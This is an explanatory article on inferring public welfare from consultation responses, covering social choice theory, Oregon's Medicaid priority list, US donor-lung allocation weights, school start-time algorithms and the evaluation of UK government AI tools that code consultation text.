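# Learning collective welfare from consultation responses for automated public decisions

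## What does it mean to learn a public's welfare from what people submit?

Learning a public's welfare from consultation responses means estimating which option would leave the people affected best off as a group, using what they wrote, ticked or ranked when a public body asked for their views. Much of the theory for doing this comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's votes, preferences or welfare into one collective decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The rest comes from utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham proposed late in the same century that governments should aim for the largest sum of individual happiness, and economists still usually add up individual welfare when they compare policies.

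Software now does part of this work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, sorts AI tools for citizen participation into nine types in *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which draws on 50 case studies from 22 countries. What people can conclude about welfare from any such tool's output depends first on the kind of material the tool receives.

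### Consultations, surveys and ballots

A consultation response is whatever a person or organisation submits when a public body invites views, whether free text, ticked boxes or both. Anyone may respond, and responding is voluntary. The OECD describes consultation as a two-way relationship in which the government exchanges feedback with citizens and stakeholders. Consultation presupposes that the issue has already been defined, so a town that consults on three bus plans learns little about a fourth that is not on the form.

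Survey researchers choose whom to ask, ideally at random, so that the respondents resemble the population, whereas people decide for themselves whether to answer a consultation. This difference can reverse a result. *Public consultations are vital*, an article by the polling company Ipsos, gives the example of a consultation on same-sex marriage that drew 77,000 responses, 67% of them opposed to the proposed law. Ipsos' own representative poll of June 2012 had found 64% support. Both figures can be accurate, because the people who responded to the consultation were not sampled to represent the public.

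A ballot is a structured statement of preference: a single choice, a ranking, a set of approved options or a list of scores. Consultations and surveys can both contain ballots, so we cannot tell from a ranking alone how the person who gave it came to take part.

### Preference, welfare and utility

A preference is what a person would choose, or says they would choose, between options. Welfare is how well that person's life goes. The two usually match, but a resident who misreads a timetable may prefer the plan that serves them worse, and a resident with a car may prefer night buses for the sake of hospital cleaners. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, criticises economists for assuming that people care only about their own circumstances, when many also care about how outcomes are distributed across the population or how the decision is made. Anyone adding up responses has to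 decide how much weight to give such concerns. If the car owner's sympathy counts in full, the cleaners' interest is counted twice, once through the cleaners and once through the car owner.

Utility is a number that represents how good an option is for one person. Ordinal information about utility gives only the order of the options, such as A first, then B, then C. Cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps, for instance that the drop from B to C is twice as large as the drop from A to B.

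Even cardinal numbers do not by themselves allow comparisons between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if only differences in utility within one person's life have meaning, each person's utility *u* could be replaced by *au* + *b*, with a different positive *a* and a different *b* for everybody, without losing information, just as converting a length from inches to centimetres loses none. To say that one person gains more than another loses, *a* must be the same for everybody, which requires a common unit of welfare that no questionnaire contains.

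A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for each option. (The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same term for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking.) The utilitarian rule is the simplest social welfare function. It adds up the utilities,

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x),

and picks the option x with the largest sum. Other functions give extra weight to people who do badly, and they can choose differently from the same utilities.

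### A town chooses a bus plan

Suppose a town of 100 people has to choose between three bus plans. Plan A adds daytime buses, plan C adds night buses, and plan B adds some of each. Fifty-five residents ride in the daytime and 45 work at night. Suppose also that we know everyone's true utilities, though no real council could know them.

| | Plan A (daytime) | Plan B (mix) | Plan C (night) |
|---|---|---|---|
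| Each of 55 daytime riders | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Each of 45 night workers | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Total for the town | 22 | 28.25 | 49.75 |

The total for A is 55 × 0.40 + 45 × 0 = 22. For B it is 19.25 + 9 = 28.25, and for C it is 13.75 + 36 = 49.75. C wins under the utilitarian rule, although 55 of the 100 residents rank A first.

If people vote on the plans two at a time, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 55 to 45, so majority voting ranks the plans A, B, C. The utility totals rank them in the opposite order. The daytime riders win every vote but have little at stake. Each loses 0.15 if the town builds C instead of A, whereas each night worker gains 0.80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have proved a general result about choices between two options. Simple majority rule maximises total utility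 if everyone has the same stake. When stakes differ, weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake maximises the total. Between A and C, that gives the daytime riders 55 × 0.15 = 8.25 units of voting weight and the night workers 45 × 0.80 = 36.

Making every resident's three utilities add up to 1 is also a choice. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, makes the same assumption in part of its analysis of voting, and explains it as giving each person an equal pool of "utility points" to spread over the options. This stops one resident from counting more than others merely because their numbers are higher. It also sets, by convention, how much one person's welfare weighs against another's. Suppose a point were worth k times as much to a daytime rider as to a night worker. Plan A would then score 22k and plan C 13.75k + 36, so A would overtake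 C once k passed about 4.4. The conclusion that C is best for the town therefore holds under considerable, but not unlimited, error in the common scale.

### From response to decision

The real town has no such table. It has forms, emails and perhaps a ballot, and it must get from those to a plan in four steps:

1. Collect responses.
2. Infer each person's preferences or utilities from what they submitted.
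3. Combine them into one result for the town.
4. Act on that result.

When the town collects responses to learn the public's welfare, it assumes that the people who respond can represent everyone affected, or that it knows enough about those who don't respond to correct for their absence. It also assumes that each response comes from a real person with something at stake.

Learning a public's welfare from what people submit requires a theory of how people answer. Manski notes that researchers can estimate the spread of preferences in a population from hypothetical choices if the respondents are a random sample of it, but that they must still make assumptions about how people understood the scenarios and what they were thinking as they replied. A common theory is the random utility model, a statistical model in which people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher utility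 for them. The model's probabilities describe behaviour, and converting them into amounts of benefit takes a further argument. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that if people favour treating a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that society values treating the young patient nine times as much.

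Combining people's preferences rests on moral as well as technical assumptions. Boutilier and colleagues list those behind the utilitarian rule: people have cardinal utilities, these can be meaningfully compared between people, and maximising their sum is the right goal. They concede that none of the three holds in every setting. More data about residents can improve the inference, but it cannot show whether the town ought to maximise the sum or protect whoever fares worst. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a paper on training AI systems with feedback from several parties, likewise distinguishes "the statistical task of preference learning" from "the normative choice of collective aggregation".

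One line of research does try to learn the combining rule from data. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) takes the utilities that various decisions gave to the members of a group, along with a policy maker's judgments of how good each decision was overall, and infers the social welfare function that would explain those judgments. In the bus town, this method would recover how the council has traded one group's interests against another's in the past. It would not show what the night workers want or whether those trade-offs were fair.

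Anyone who acts on the result assumes that the score includes everything that should affect the decision, or that somebody has already dealt with the rest. Noothigattu and colleagues take the second approach. They built their system for dilemmas facing driverless cars, using the judgments of 1.3 million visitors to a website called Moral Machine. Its steps are data collection, learning, summarisation (merging the individual models into one model of society) and aggregation by a voting rule. They use the vote only when every technical way out has failed and the law does not determine the answer. A town would similarly have to rule out any plan it cannot afford or lawfully run before comparing totals.

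British health care already uses a version of the whole chain, with surveys in place of consultations. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for, using average values for states of health that researchers estimated from people's stated choices. Manski considers this a remarkable case of a real planner using utilitarian analysis based on data, but doubts that the value scale captures what people want from their health.

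### Four ways the town could get it wrong

First, a ballot can hide how strongly residents prefer one plan to another. If residents mark only their favourite plan, the council sees 55 votes for A and 45 for C. It would see the same count in a different town where the daytime riders depended on A and the night workers could easily get a lift home. In that town, the utilitarian rule would indeed pick A. Asking for full rankings would not distinguish the two towns either. Boutilier and colleagues still defend using rankings, arguing that most people find it much easier to order options than to put numbers on them.

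People decide for themselves whether to respond to a consultation, and those who do may differ from the affected population as a whole. This is called self-selection. Night workers, for example, may be asleep during the drop-in session at the library, or may have given up on a council that has never run a bus after eleven. Even a perfect reading of every submitted form would then undercount the people with the most to gain.

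Residents may also answer strategically, to influence the outcome. A daytime rider who learns that the council will add up scores has a reason to give A full marks and C nothing, whatever they think of C. The town will misread these scores if it treats them as a report of how the rider feels.

Some answers don't come from real residents. A taxi firm that dislikes night buses could submit hundreds of invented objections, and software that counts themes would report strong local opposition to plan C. Fixing one of these problems can also make another worse. Asking for scores instead of a single choice lets the night workers show how much they care, but it gives everyone more room to exaggerate.

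### How much the software decides

The consequences of such mistakes depend on how far the public body lets the process run without a person looking at it.

At the lowest degree of automation, software summarises the responses and officials do the rest. The British government's Consult tool, for example, finds recurring themes in free-text answers. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, states that "the tool makes no decisions". The government plans to roll the tool out fully across departments in 2027, according to its sign-up notice, *Consult* (2026). An official who doubts a summary can read the responses, but the summary still shapes what the official notices, so a theme that the software misses may never influence the decision.

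A further degree lets responses set the value weights of a formula, which determine how much each criterion counts, and the formula then runs automatically. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes how every lung transplant candidate in the United States receives such a score, which fixes their priority for each organ on offer. Comparisons of the criteria by 196 participants were one input to the weights, and Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, cautioned the responsible committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey". Because a formula applies the results of one consultation to thousands of later cases, a mistaken weight keeps affecting decisions until somebody changes it.

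At the highest degree, a system infers people's preferences and applies them to each new case, including cases nobody asked them about. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built such a system for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food to charities. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of their own views. For every donation, the models rank the possible recipients and a points system combines the rankings. The researchers tested the system on historical data and designed its output as recommendations for the staff who allocate the food, so a person made the final decision there too.

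## What happened when public bodies built public values into a formula?

Oregon tried to put its residents' values into a formula almost thirty years before 412 Food Rescue built models of its donors and volunteers. Oregon followed the same steps as the bus town.

### Oregon's Medicaid list, 1989 to 1994

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, which the states run within federal rules. In 1989 Oregon's legislature decided to cover every resident below the poverty line and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. It set up a Health Services Commission of 11 members to rank treatments in order of importance. The legislature would then draw a line on the list where its budget ran out, and Medicaid would pay for every treatment above it.

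The commission consulted the public through community meetings and a telephone survey. About a thousand people came to the 47 meetings, held in 1990, and discussed what they valued in health care. Roughly seven in ten of them worked in health or mental health care, and only about one in twenty-five was on Medicaid, so few of the people who stood to lose treatments took part. In the survey of 1,001 residents, interviewers described about 30 states of health, such as being unable to walk without help, and asked people to rate each one from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

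Only the survey produced numbers for the formula. For each pairing of a condition with a treatment, doctors estimated how likely each outcome was with the treatment and without it. Multiplying these probabilities by the survey's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gave an average quality of life in each case, and the difference between the two averages was the treatment's net benefit. The commission then calculated

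priority score = cost ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts),

and put the treatments with the lowest scores at the top. This is the utilitarian rule applied to a fixed budget. If every estimate is right, working down the list buys the largest total of health for the money.

The first list, of May 1990, covered more than 1,600 pairings and embarrassed the commission. David Hadorn, a physician and health policy researcher, gave the best-known examples in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Capping a tooth cost $38.10 and brought a net benefit of 0.08 for 4 years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if untreated, cost $4,015 and brought a net benefit of 0.71 for 48 years. Both cost a little under $120 per year of full health, and the tooth ranked one place above the surgery. The arithmetic is correct, but one operation costs as much as about 105 capped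 teeth, and the formula treats 105 small benefits as equal to one very large one.

Hadorn thought the list conflicted with a moral conviction that we must save an identifiable person's life if we can, whatever else the money would buy. Another physician, David Eddy, blamed crude estimates of costs and benefits more. Better data would fix the list if Eddy was right, but would leave the offending comparisons in place if Hadorn was.

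The commission dropped the cost formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, drawing on the values people had raised at the meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments by net benefit. Its members then moved by hand any item whose position seemed unreasonable to them. The resulting 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

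Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined this list in *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) and found that net benefit had little effect on the final order. The telephone survey affected the ranking only through net benefit, so its influence must have been even smaller. The commissioners' categories and hand adjustments mostly determined the order.

Even so, the survey helped to defeat the plan. Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and in August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services refused it because, the department said, the list conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department objected that the ranking relied on judgments that life with a disability is worth less, made largely by people who had no such disability. Suppose a treatment saves two people for ten years each, and one of them will use a wheelchair afterwards,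 a state that the survey's respondents rate at 0.7. The formula then counts saving that person as 7 years of full health, compared with 10 for the other.

Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings, ranked the treatments again and won approval in March 1993. When the plan started in February 1994, its ranking no longer used anything that 1,001 residents had said by telephone. The plan paid for the first 565 of 696 items and covered more than 100,000 people who previously had no coverage.

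### Donor lungs: from classes to a score

The American formula for donor lungs, unlike Oregon's, is in daily use. Until March 2023, the rules sorted candidates into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked people only within each class. In an example from Miller and Alcorn's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021), a very urgent patient with a compatible blood type, 251 nautical miles from the donor, could not rank above a patient with an identical blood type 249 miles away, because a class boundary ran at 250.

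The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules for sharing organs, wanted to replace the classes with a single score. Each candidate would get a rating from 0 to 100 on every criterion, and the score would be the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its criterion's value weight. With a weight of 25% on urgency, an urgency rating of 75.608 would contribute 18.902 points. The OPTN's lung committee asked the public to help set the weights through the analytic hierarchy process.

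### How pairwise ratings become weights

In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare criteria two at a time. They say which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A calculation then finds the weights whose ratios best fit the answers.

Suppose somebody rates urgency over survival after the transplant at 3, survival over placement efficiency (roughly, closeness to the donor) at 2, and urgency over efficiency at 6. These answers are perfectly consistent, since 3 × 2 = 6. If efficiency counts as 1, survival is 2 and urgency is 6. Dividing each by the total of 9 gives weights of 0.67 for urgency, 0.22 for survival and 0.11 for efficiency.

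People are rarely so consistent. If the same person had rated urgency over efficiency at 9, no weights could match all three answers, so the method could only fit them approximately. With three criteria, it takes the geometric mean of each criterion's ratings against all three, counting 1 for the criterion against itself. For urgency that is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 9, or 3. The same calculation gives 0.87 for survival and 0.38 for efficiency, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.71, 0.21 and 0.09. Urgency now weighs about 3.4 times as much as survival, although the person said 3. Something like this happened to the lung committee. According to the OPTN (2020) minutes of 23 October, some members had tried to weight urgency and survival equally, but urgency came out well ahead. Staff explained that the calculation uses all the comparisons at once.

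A more serious problem is that a weight cannot be interpreted without knowing the range it applies to. "Urgency matters three times as much as distance" could refer to a difference in distance of ten miles or three thousand. The participants compared the names of criteria without being told how many miles they were trading for how many days of life.

### Who weighed the criteria

The 2020 exercise drew 196 people. According to the OPTN (2020) minutes of 15 October, 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients, 9% worked for organisations that recover organs from donors, 7% were other professionals, 5% were "general public/other" and 4% worked in tissue-matching laboratories. The patient group included relatives and donors. Two-thirds of the group were transplant recipients or their families, and 17%, about ten people, were candidates still waiting or their families. Many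 of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

Hospital professionals would have dominated a simple average, so Alcorn also reported results in which each of the six groups counts equally. That solves one problem and creates another. About 86 hospital professionals then share the same influence as about ten members of the general public, so each of the ten counts for almost nine professionals. (Later sections take up better ways to correct for who responds.)

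The most quoted contrast in the results depends on those ten people. The existing lung score gave 67% of its weight to urgency and 33% to survival after the transplant. The general public nearly reversed these weights, giving urgency 36% and survival 64%, while hospital professionals chose 56% and 44%. The form defined survival as surviving the first year, and according to the minutes many participants' comments dealt with longer survival, so these figures don't establish that Americans want lungs to go to the patients who will live longest with them. Still, all six groups gave survival more weight than the policy did, which is harder to attribute to a few unusual respondents.

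### The weights hidden in past decisions

The old rules contained no overall weights, but researchers can infer some from the order in which the rules ranked people. The OPTN and the research institute RTI did this with years of records of who came where on the list for each donated lung. They looked for the weighted score that would come closest to reproducing the lists, much as one might infer a shopper's priorities from what they buy. (A later section turns to methods that infer a whole social welfare function from past decisions.)

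The weight on closeness to the donor came out at 81%. This figure also depends on the range of distances, because it compares a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than surgeons would normally carry a lung. Alcorn notes that over more realistic distances the weight falls far below 81% but remains the largest.

The table sets these inferred weights beside the ones people chose and the ones the OPTN adopted. All figures are percentages.

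| Criterion | Past policy, inferred | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Adopted, 2023 | Revised, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5 | 10 (probably 19) | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donor | none | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

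The community's column adds up to 98, which rounding can explain, but the committee's adds up to only 91, which is too low to be a rounding error. The committee's 10% for biology (blood type, height and antibodies that rule out many donors) is almost certainly a misprint for 19%. Alcorn reports that the committee's weights came to 54% for equity and 46% for utility. Urgency, survival and efficiency make up exactly 46%. Children get 26% and past donors 9%, which leaves 19% of the equity share for biology. The trade-offs that staff later calculated between blood type and distance also fit 19%.

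With the correction, the committee and the community largely agree. They differ by nine points each on urgency and survival, and by at most four on everything else. Both are very far from past policy on distance.

### What the weights meant in miles

Staff then translated the weights into exchange rates so the committee could see what its answers implied. The OPTN (2020) minutes of 21 October give the rates for urgency. Under existing policy, having one day less to live without a transplant counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. Under the community's weights, it counted as much as being 27.2 nautical miles closer, and under the committee's own weights, 47. One member found the results unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had come with numbers.

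Staff had considered a method that does attach numbers, the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between fully described cases. They rejected it because they thought it worked less well with patients. Even the simpler exercise distressed some patients, who felt they were playing God.

When the committee repeated the exercise two days later, the weight on efficiency fell to 6%, even though members had spent hours discussing the practical trouble of flying teams across the country. Staff pointed out that this meant crossing the whole country for a difference of 15 points on the old 100-point lung score, and a member doubted that the committee really wanted this. The ratings were sincere and the calculation was sound, but the people who gave the ratings did not recognise the result as their view.

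### From public weights to adopted weights

The committee therefore treated the weights as a starting point and tested alternatives in a computer simulation of the waiting list. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used machine learning to chart how much each change in weight would advance one goal and set back another.

Sometimes the committee kept the community's weights after these tests. It kept the 10% weight for efficiency, which the simulation suggested would cut deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260 while increasing the median distance between donor and recipient from 195 to 353 nautical miles. It also kept the weight of about 20% for children, above which the MIT analysis found little further improvement in their access to transplants.

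Elsewhere the committee overrode the community. It gave past living donors 5% of the score instead of the community's 11%, reasoning that few of them ever need a lung and that a larger share would have to come out of another criterion. It also raised urgency and survival to 25% each. Miller and Alcorn say that the community wanted about a quarter of the score for each, but Alcorn's table, which weights the groups equally, has 18% and 19%. The community did support giving the two equal weight.

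Choosing weights from the simulation results required a further value judgment. With efficiency at 10%, giving urgency twice the weight of survival led to 231 simulated deaths on the waiting list, compared with 260 under equal weights. The committee preferred equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. A committee concerned only with deaths on the list would have preferred the heavier weight on urgency.

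The committee also chose the rating scales, which the public had not weighed. It used a curve for urgency, so that losing one day matters more to a patient with four days left than to one with a hundred. Miller and Alcorn defend the curve by classing urgency as a matter of equity. They write that a straight line would be right for a pure measure of utility, because every day of life counts the same. Yet the split of 54 to 46 in Alcorn's report works only if urgency counts as utility, so their defence of the curve depends on moving urgency from utility to equity.

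Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that the weights became design features in an optimisation more than statements of values. That fits the record, though the optimisation did not replace the committee's values. It let the committee see the consequences of those values before they affected anyone's place on the list.

### What happened to patients, and why the weights changed

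The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. A year later the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, published the first results in *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*. Transplants had risen from 281 to 327 for every 100 patient-years of waiting, and removals from the list because of death or severe illness had fallen 29%, from 24 to 17. The simulation had predicted the fall in deaths, but also a slight fall in the transplant rate. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the score's effect from everything else that changed, such as the supply of donors. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* gives a record 3,404 lung transplants for 2024.

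The OPTN had to correct the blood type scale in September 2023, about six months after the start. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, finds that access seems to have improved for women and shorter patients, with no loss of short-term survival, but that patients with blood type O remain at a disadvantage. It also reports longer journeys and a rise in allocation out of sequence, where an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the list.

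Allocation out of sequence led to the revision. HRSA reported in October 2025 that it had increased with the introduction of the new score, and argued that compliance had fallen most where the score had changed allocation most. The lung committee was not persuaded. The OPTN (2025) minutes of 17 November record that all 12 members who voted wanted no change for the time being. Several pointed out that compliance had recently improved on its own, and the simulations suggested slightly worse access for children and short patients. When asked which option they would take if forced to choose, nine picked a version with 15% for efficiency and three abstained.

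Three days later the OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency to 15%. According to a public comment posted by HRSA, the new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* gives shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance as the reasons for the change. HRSA does not expect it to end out-of-sequence allocation altogether.

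To make room for the extra 5 points, the board multiplied every other weight by 85/90. Suppose patient P leads patient Q by 3 points on all the medical and access criteria together, and Q leads by 2.5 points on efficiency because Q's hospital is closer. Under the 2023 weights P gets the first offer, by half a point. Under the revised weights P's lead shrinks to 2.83 while Q's grows to 3.75, and Q gets it. (The real effect varies with distance, because the board also replaced the distance scale.)

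Scaling everything down in proportion is a choice about who loses points, even if it looks neutral. In a comment on HRSA's page, Neeraj Sinha objected that it took points from patients with hard-to-match biology to solve an operational problem. If the 15% had to stay, he wanted the points to come entirely from the priority for children. He also argued that a measure that took about six months to start was hardly an emergency. William Simmons, a transplant patient, complained in another comment that the board had not asked the public before deciding. The community had ranked efficiency last in 2020, and nobody repeated the exercise before efficiency's weight was raised.

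### School start times in Boston and San Francisco

In Boston, the public stopped the formula before it took effect. The city's schools started at staggered times so that one bus could serve several schools, and many teenagers had to be in class by about 7:30, earlier than doctors recommend. In 2017 the school district asked MIT researchers to compute better times. One of them, Dimitris Bertsimas, later worked on the lung analysis.

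More than 10,000 people answered the district's survey about the start times they preferred, but officials set the goals. The School Committee, which governs the district, voted for later starts for older pupils and earlier finishes for younger ones, and the district wanted to spend less on buses.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe the method in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019). In simplified form, the algorithm looks for the timetable with the lowest value of

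sum over schools of (penalty for this school at this time) + sum over pairs of schools (bus cost of this pair of times).

Survey answers can affect only the penalties for each school, where they are one consideration among several. They can't affect the second sum, which accounts for much of the difficulty because moving one school changes which buses are free for the others. A parent could tell the district that 8:30 was best for their family, but had no way to say in the survey whether they would accept a 7:15 start so that teenagers across the city could sleep longer.

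Many families faced that trade-off in December 2017, when the district announced new times for 84% of its schools. Some primary schools were to start at 7:15 and finish in the early afternoon, when many parents are still at work. Parents protested at packed meetings, and the district withdrew the timetable within weeks.

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *Wired* in 2018 that the angry parents were mostly white, although white children made up only about 15% of the pupils in Boston's public schools. If so, the protest represented the city's families no better than Oregon's meetings represented people on Medicaid. The parents' complaint may still have been right, since a parent who works fixed shifts has more trouble with a 7:15 start than one who can work from home. That parent is also less likely to be free for a meeting.

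In 2021, some of the same researchers helped San Francisco change the times of its 133 schools, and the new timetable went into effect. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2023) describes the approach. The researchers computed several schedules, officials compared them and said what was wrong with each, and the researchers turned the objections into new constraints and computed again. Officials made the final choice from the resulting schedules, so they did not have to fix all their goals in advance and then accept the best answer.

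This probably helped, because people often notice that they care about something only when a concrete plan violates it, as the lung committee did when it saw its weights expressed in miles. But the two cities also differed in other ways. A California law required later starts for high schools, so San Francisco had to move many of its schools anyway and could point to the state when parents complained. The method also didn't give families more say, because officials discovered their own unstated values in the office rather than hearing those of families at public meetings.

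### Who chose the criteria

In each case, someone other than the public decided what the formula would measure. Oregon's commissioners chose to divide by cost, and later chose the 17 categories. The lung committee settled its list of criteria in 2019, guided by federal law, and the 196 participants could weigh only the criteria on that list, which did not include quality of life after a transplant. Boston's families gave their preferences about start times, but the School Committee and the district had set the main goals of the algorithm that used them.

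Suppose the council in the bus town scores each plan on two criteria, the benefit to daytime riders and the benefit to night workers. Plan A gets 22 and 0, plan B gets 19.25 and 9, and plan C gets 13.75 and 36. If both criteria have a weight of 1, C wins with 49.75. C still wins if the council cuts the weight on night workers to 0.5 or even 0.25, and A overtakes it only below about 0.23. A consultation on the weights would therefore have to go badly wrong to change the decision. But if whoever designs the form thinks of buses as a daytime service and leaves out the second criterion, A beats C by 22 to 13.75, and C cannot win whatever residents say about the remaining criterion.

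## How are written responses turned into data, and what is lost?

If the council's form leaves out a night worker's interests, the worker can still object in the comments box. In a town of 100 people, somebody can read every comment in an afternoon. But the British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). Before officials can use that much text, somebody has to reduce it to a list of themes with a count for each.

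Analysts traditionally code responses by hand. They read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then mark which themes each of the remaining responses contains. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) puts the recommended sample at 100 to 200 responses. Language models can now do most of this work, in much the same order.

### From comments to counts

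Consult, the British government's tool, passes the responses through a chain of instructions to a language model. The steps below follow DSIT's record, with the editing by officials that the Scottish Government tried out in 2025:

1. The model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. It reads the responses to a question in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
3. It merges themes that overlap and rewords them so that they favour neither side.
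4. Officials who work on the policy edit the list.
5. The model goes through the responses one at a time and marks every theme that applies.
6. A dashboard shows how many responses contain each theme.

The rewording in step 3 makes the list neutral but hides disagreement. "Night buses would change my life" and "night buses would wake my children" can both end up under "night service". An official can tell them apart by combining the theme with the label from step 1, but not from the theme count alone. In the Scottish trial, reviewers sometimes marked a response "Other" because they needed somewhere to record that it was negative.

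The officials' editing can add detail or remove it. In the Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, the officials split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one theme for each characteristic, because they knew which decisions lay ahead. But when they later checked the labels, they added "Other" to 14% of responses, and in hindsight they felt that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of these points. Much of the loss therefore happened when software and officials shortened the list, before the model labelled any responses.

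Rare points are the easiest to lose. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a tool, CAT, that keeps a separate list of points that few people raise but that may matter for policy. Officials also read a random sample of responses to look for missing themes. In the department's example, where 15 themes each appear in at least 5% of 5,000 responses, officials should start by reading 120 responses. A sample of that size has only a 0.2% chance of missing a particular theme that appears in 5% of responses (0.95^120), but an 89% chance of missing a point made in five of the 5,000.

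### How the F1 score works

Evaluators judge step 5 mainly by the F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match. Suppose a resident writes that she finishes work at two in the morning, feels unsafe walking home and could not afford a dearer ticket. A reviewer marks three themes: shift work, safety and fares. The software marks only shift work and safety. Its precision, the share of its labels that the reviewer also chose, is 2/2 = 1. Its recall, the share of the reviewer's labels that it found, is 2/3. The score is

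F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67 = 0.8.

If the software had also marked "noise", its precision would have fallen to 2/3 and its F1 score to 0.67. The evaluators score every response and average the scores.

The average F1 score does not show whether mistakes cancel out. If the software overlooks safety in 50 comments and wrongly marks it in 50 others, the total for safety is still right. If it instead wrongly marks safety in 100 comments, the total is 100 too high, though the effect on the average F1 score may be similar.

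### What the Consult evaluations found

The Scottish consultation drew over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Consult's average F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60% of responses. Makinson and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' changes had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they regard as the main influence on policy recommendations.

The figures for one question are less reassuring. Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 responses, and theme B second, with 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B led by 329 to 250. The reviewers removed A from 84 responses and added it to only 16, so most of Consult's mistakes on that theme were assigning it to responses where it didn't belong. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places in the ranking.

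The Independent Water Commission, a government-commissioned review of the water sector, used Consult on more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives Consult F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, compared with 0.74 between the groups. It also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those percentages are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match a group and each group had one. For example, if a hypothetical third group of experts agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and all three agreed on 40% of responses, it would match at least one of the others 55 + 55 − 40 = 70% of the time without being any better than they are.

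The largest test used a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, reports in *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

### What a reviewer's agreement can show

In Scotland and at the DWP, reviewers opened each response with Consult's labels already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. They accepted most of the labels, but they might have chosen different ones on a blank form. The median review took 23 seconds in Scotland and 19 at the DWP, and a reviewer working at that speed may leave a doubtful label in place or overlook a missing one.

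When reviewers start from the software's draft, the software also looks better than people. Suppose Consult marks a comment with cost and safety. One reviewer adds shift work, and another adds fares. Each reviewer's F1 score against Consult is 0.8, but their score against each other is 0.67, because their labels differ by two changes instead of one. Consult therefore appears to agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, regardless of whose labels are correct.

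The DWP scores also come from different rounds of review, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between rounds. For answers submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers in the earlier round, and about 0.86 against one reviewer in the later round. Either clearer themes or more lenient reviewing could explain the increase.

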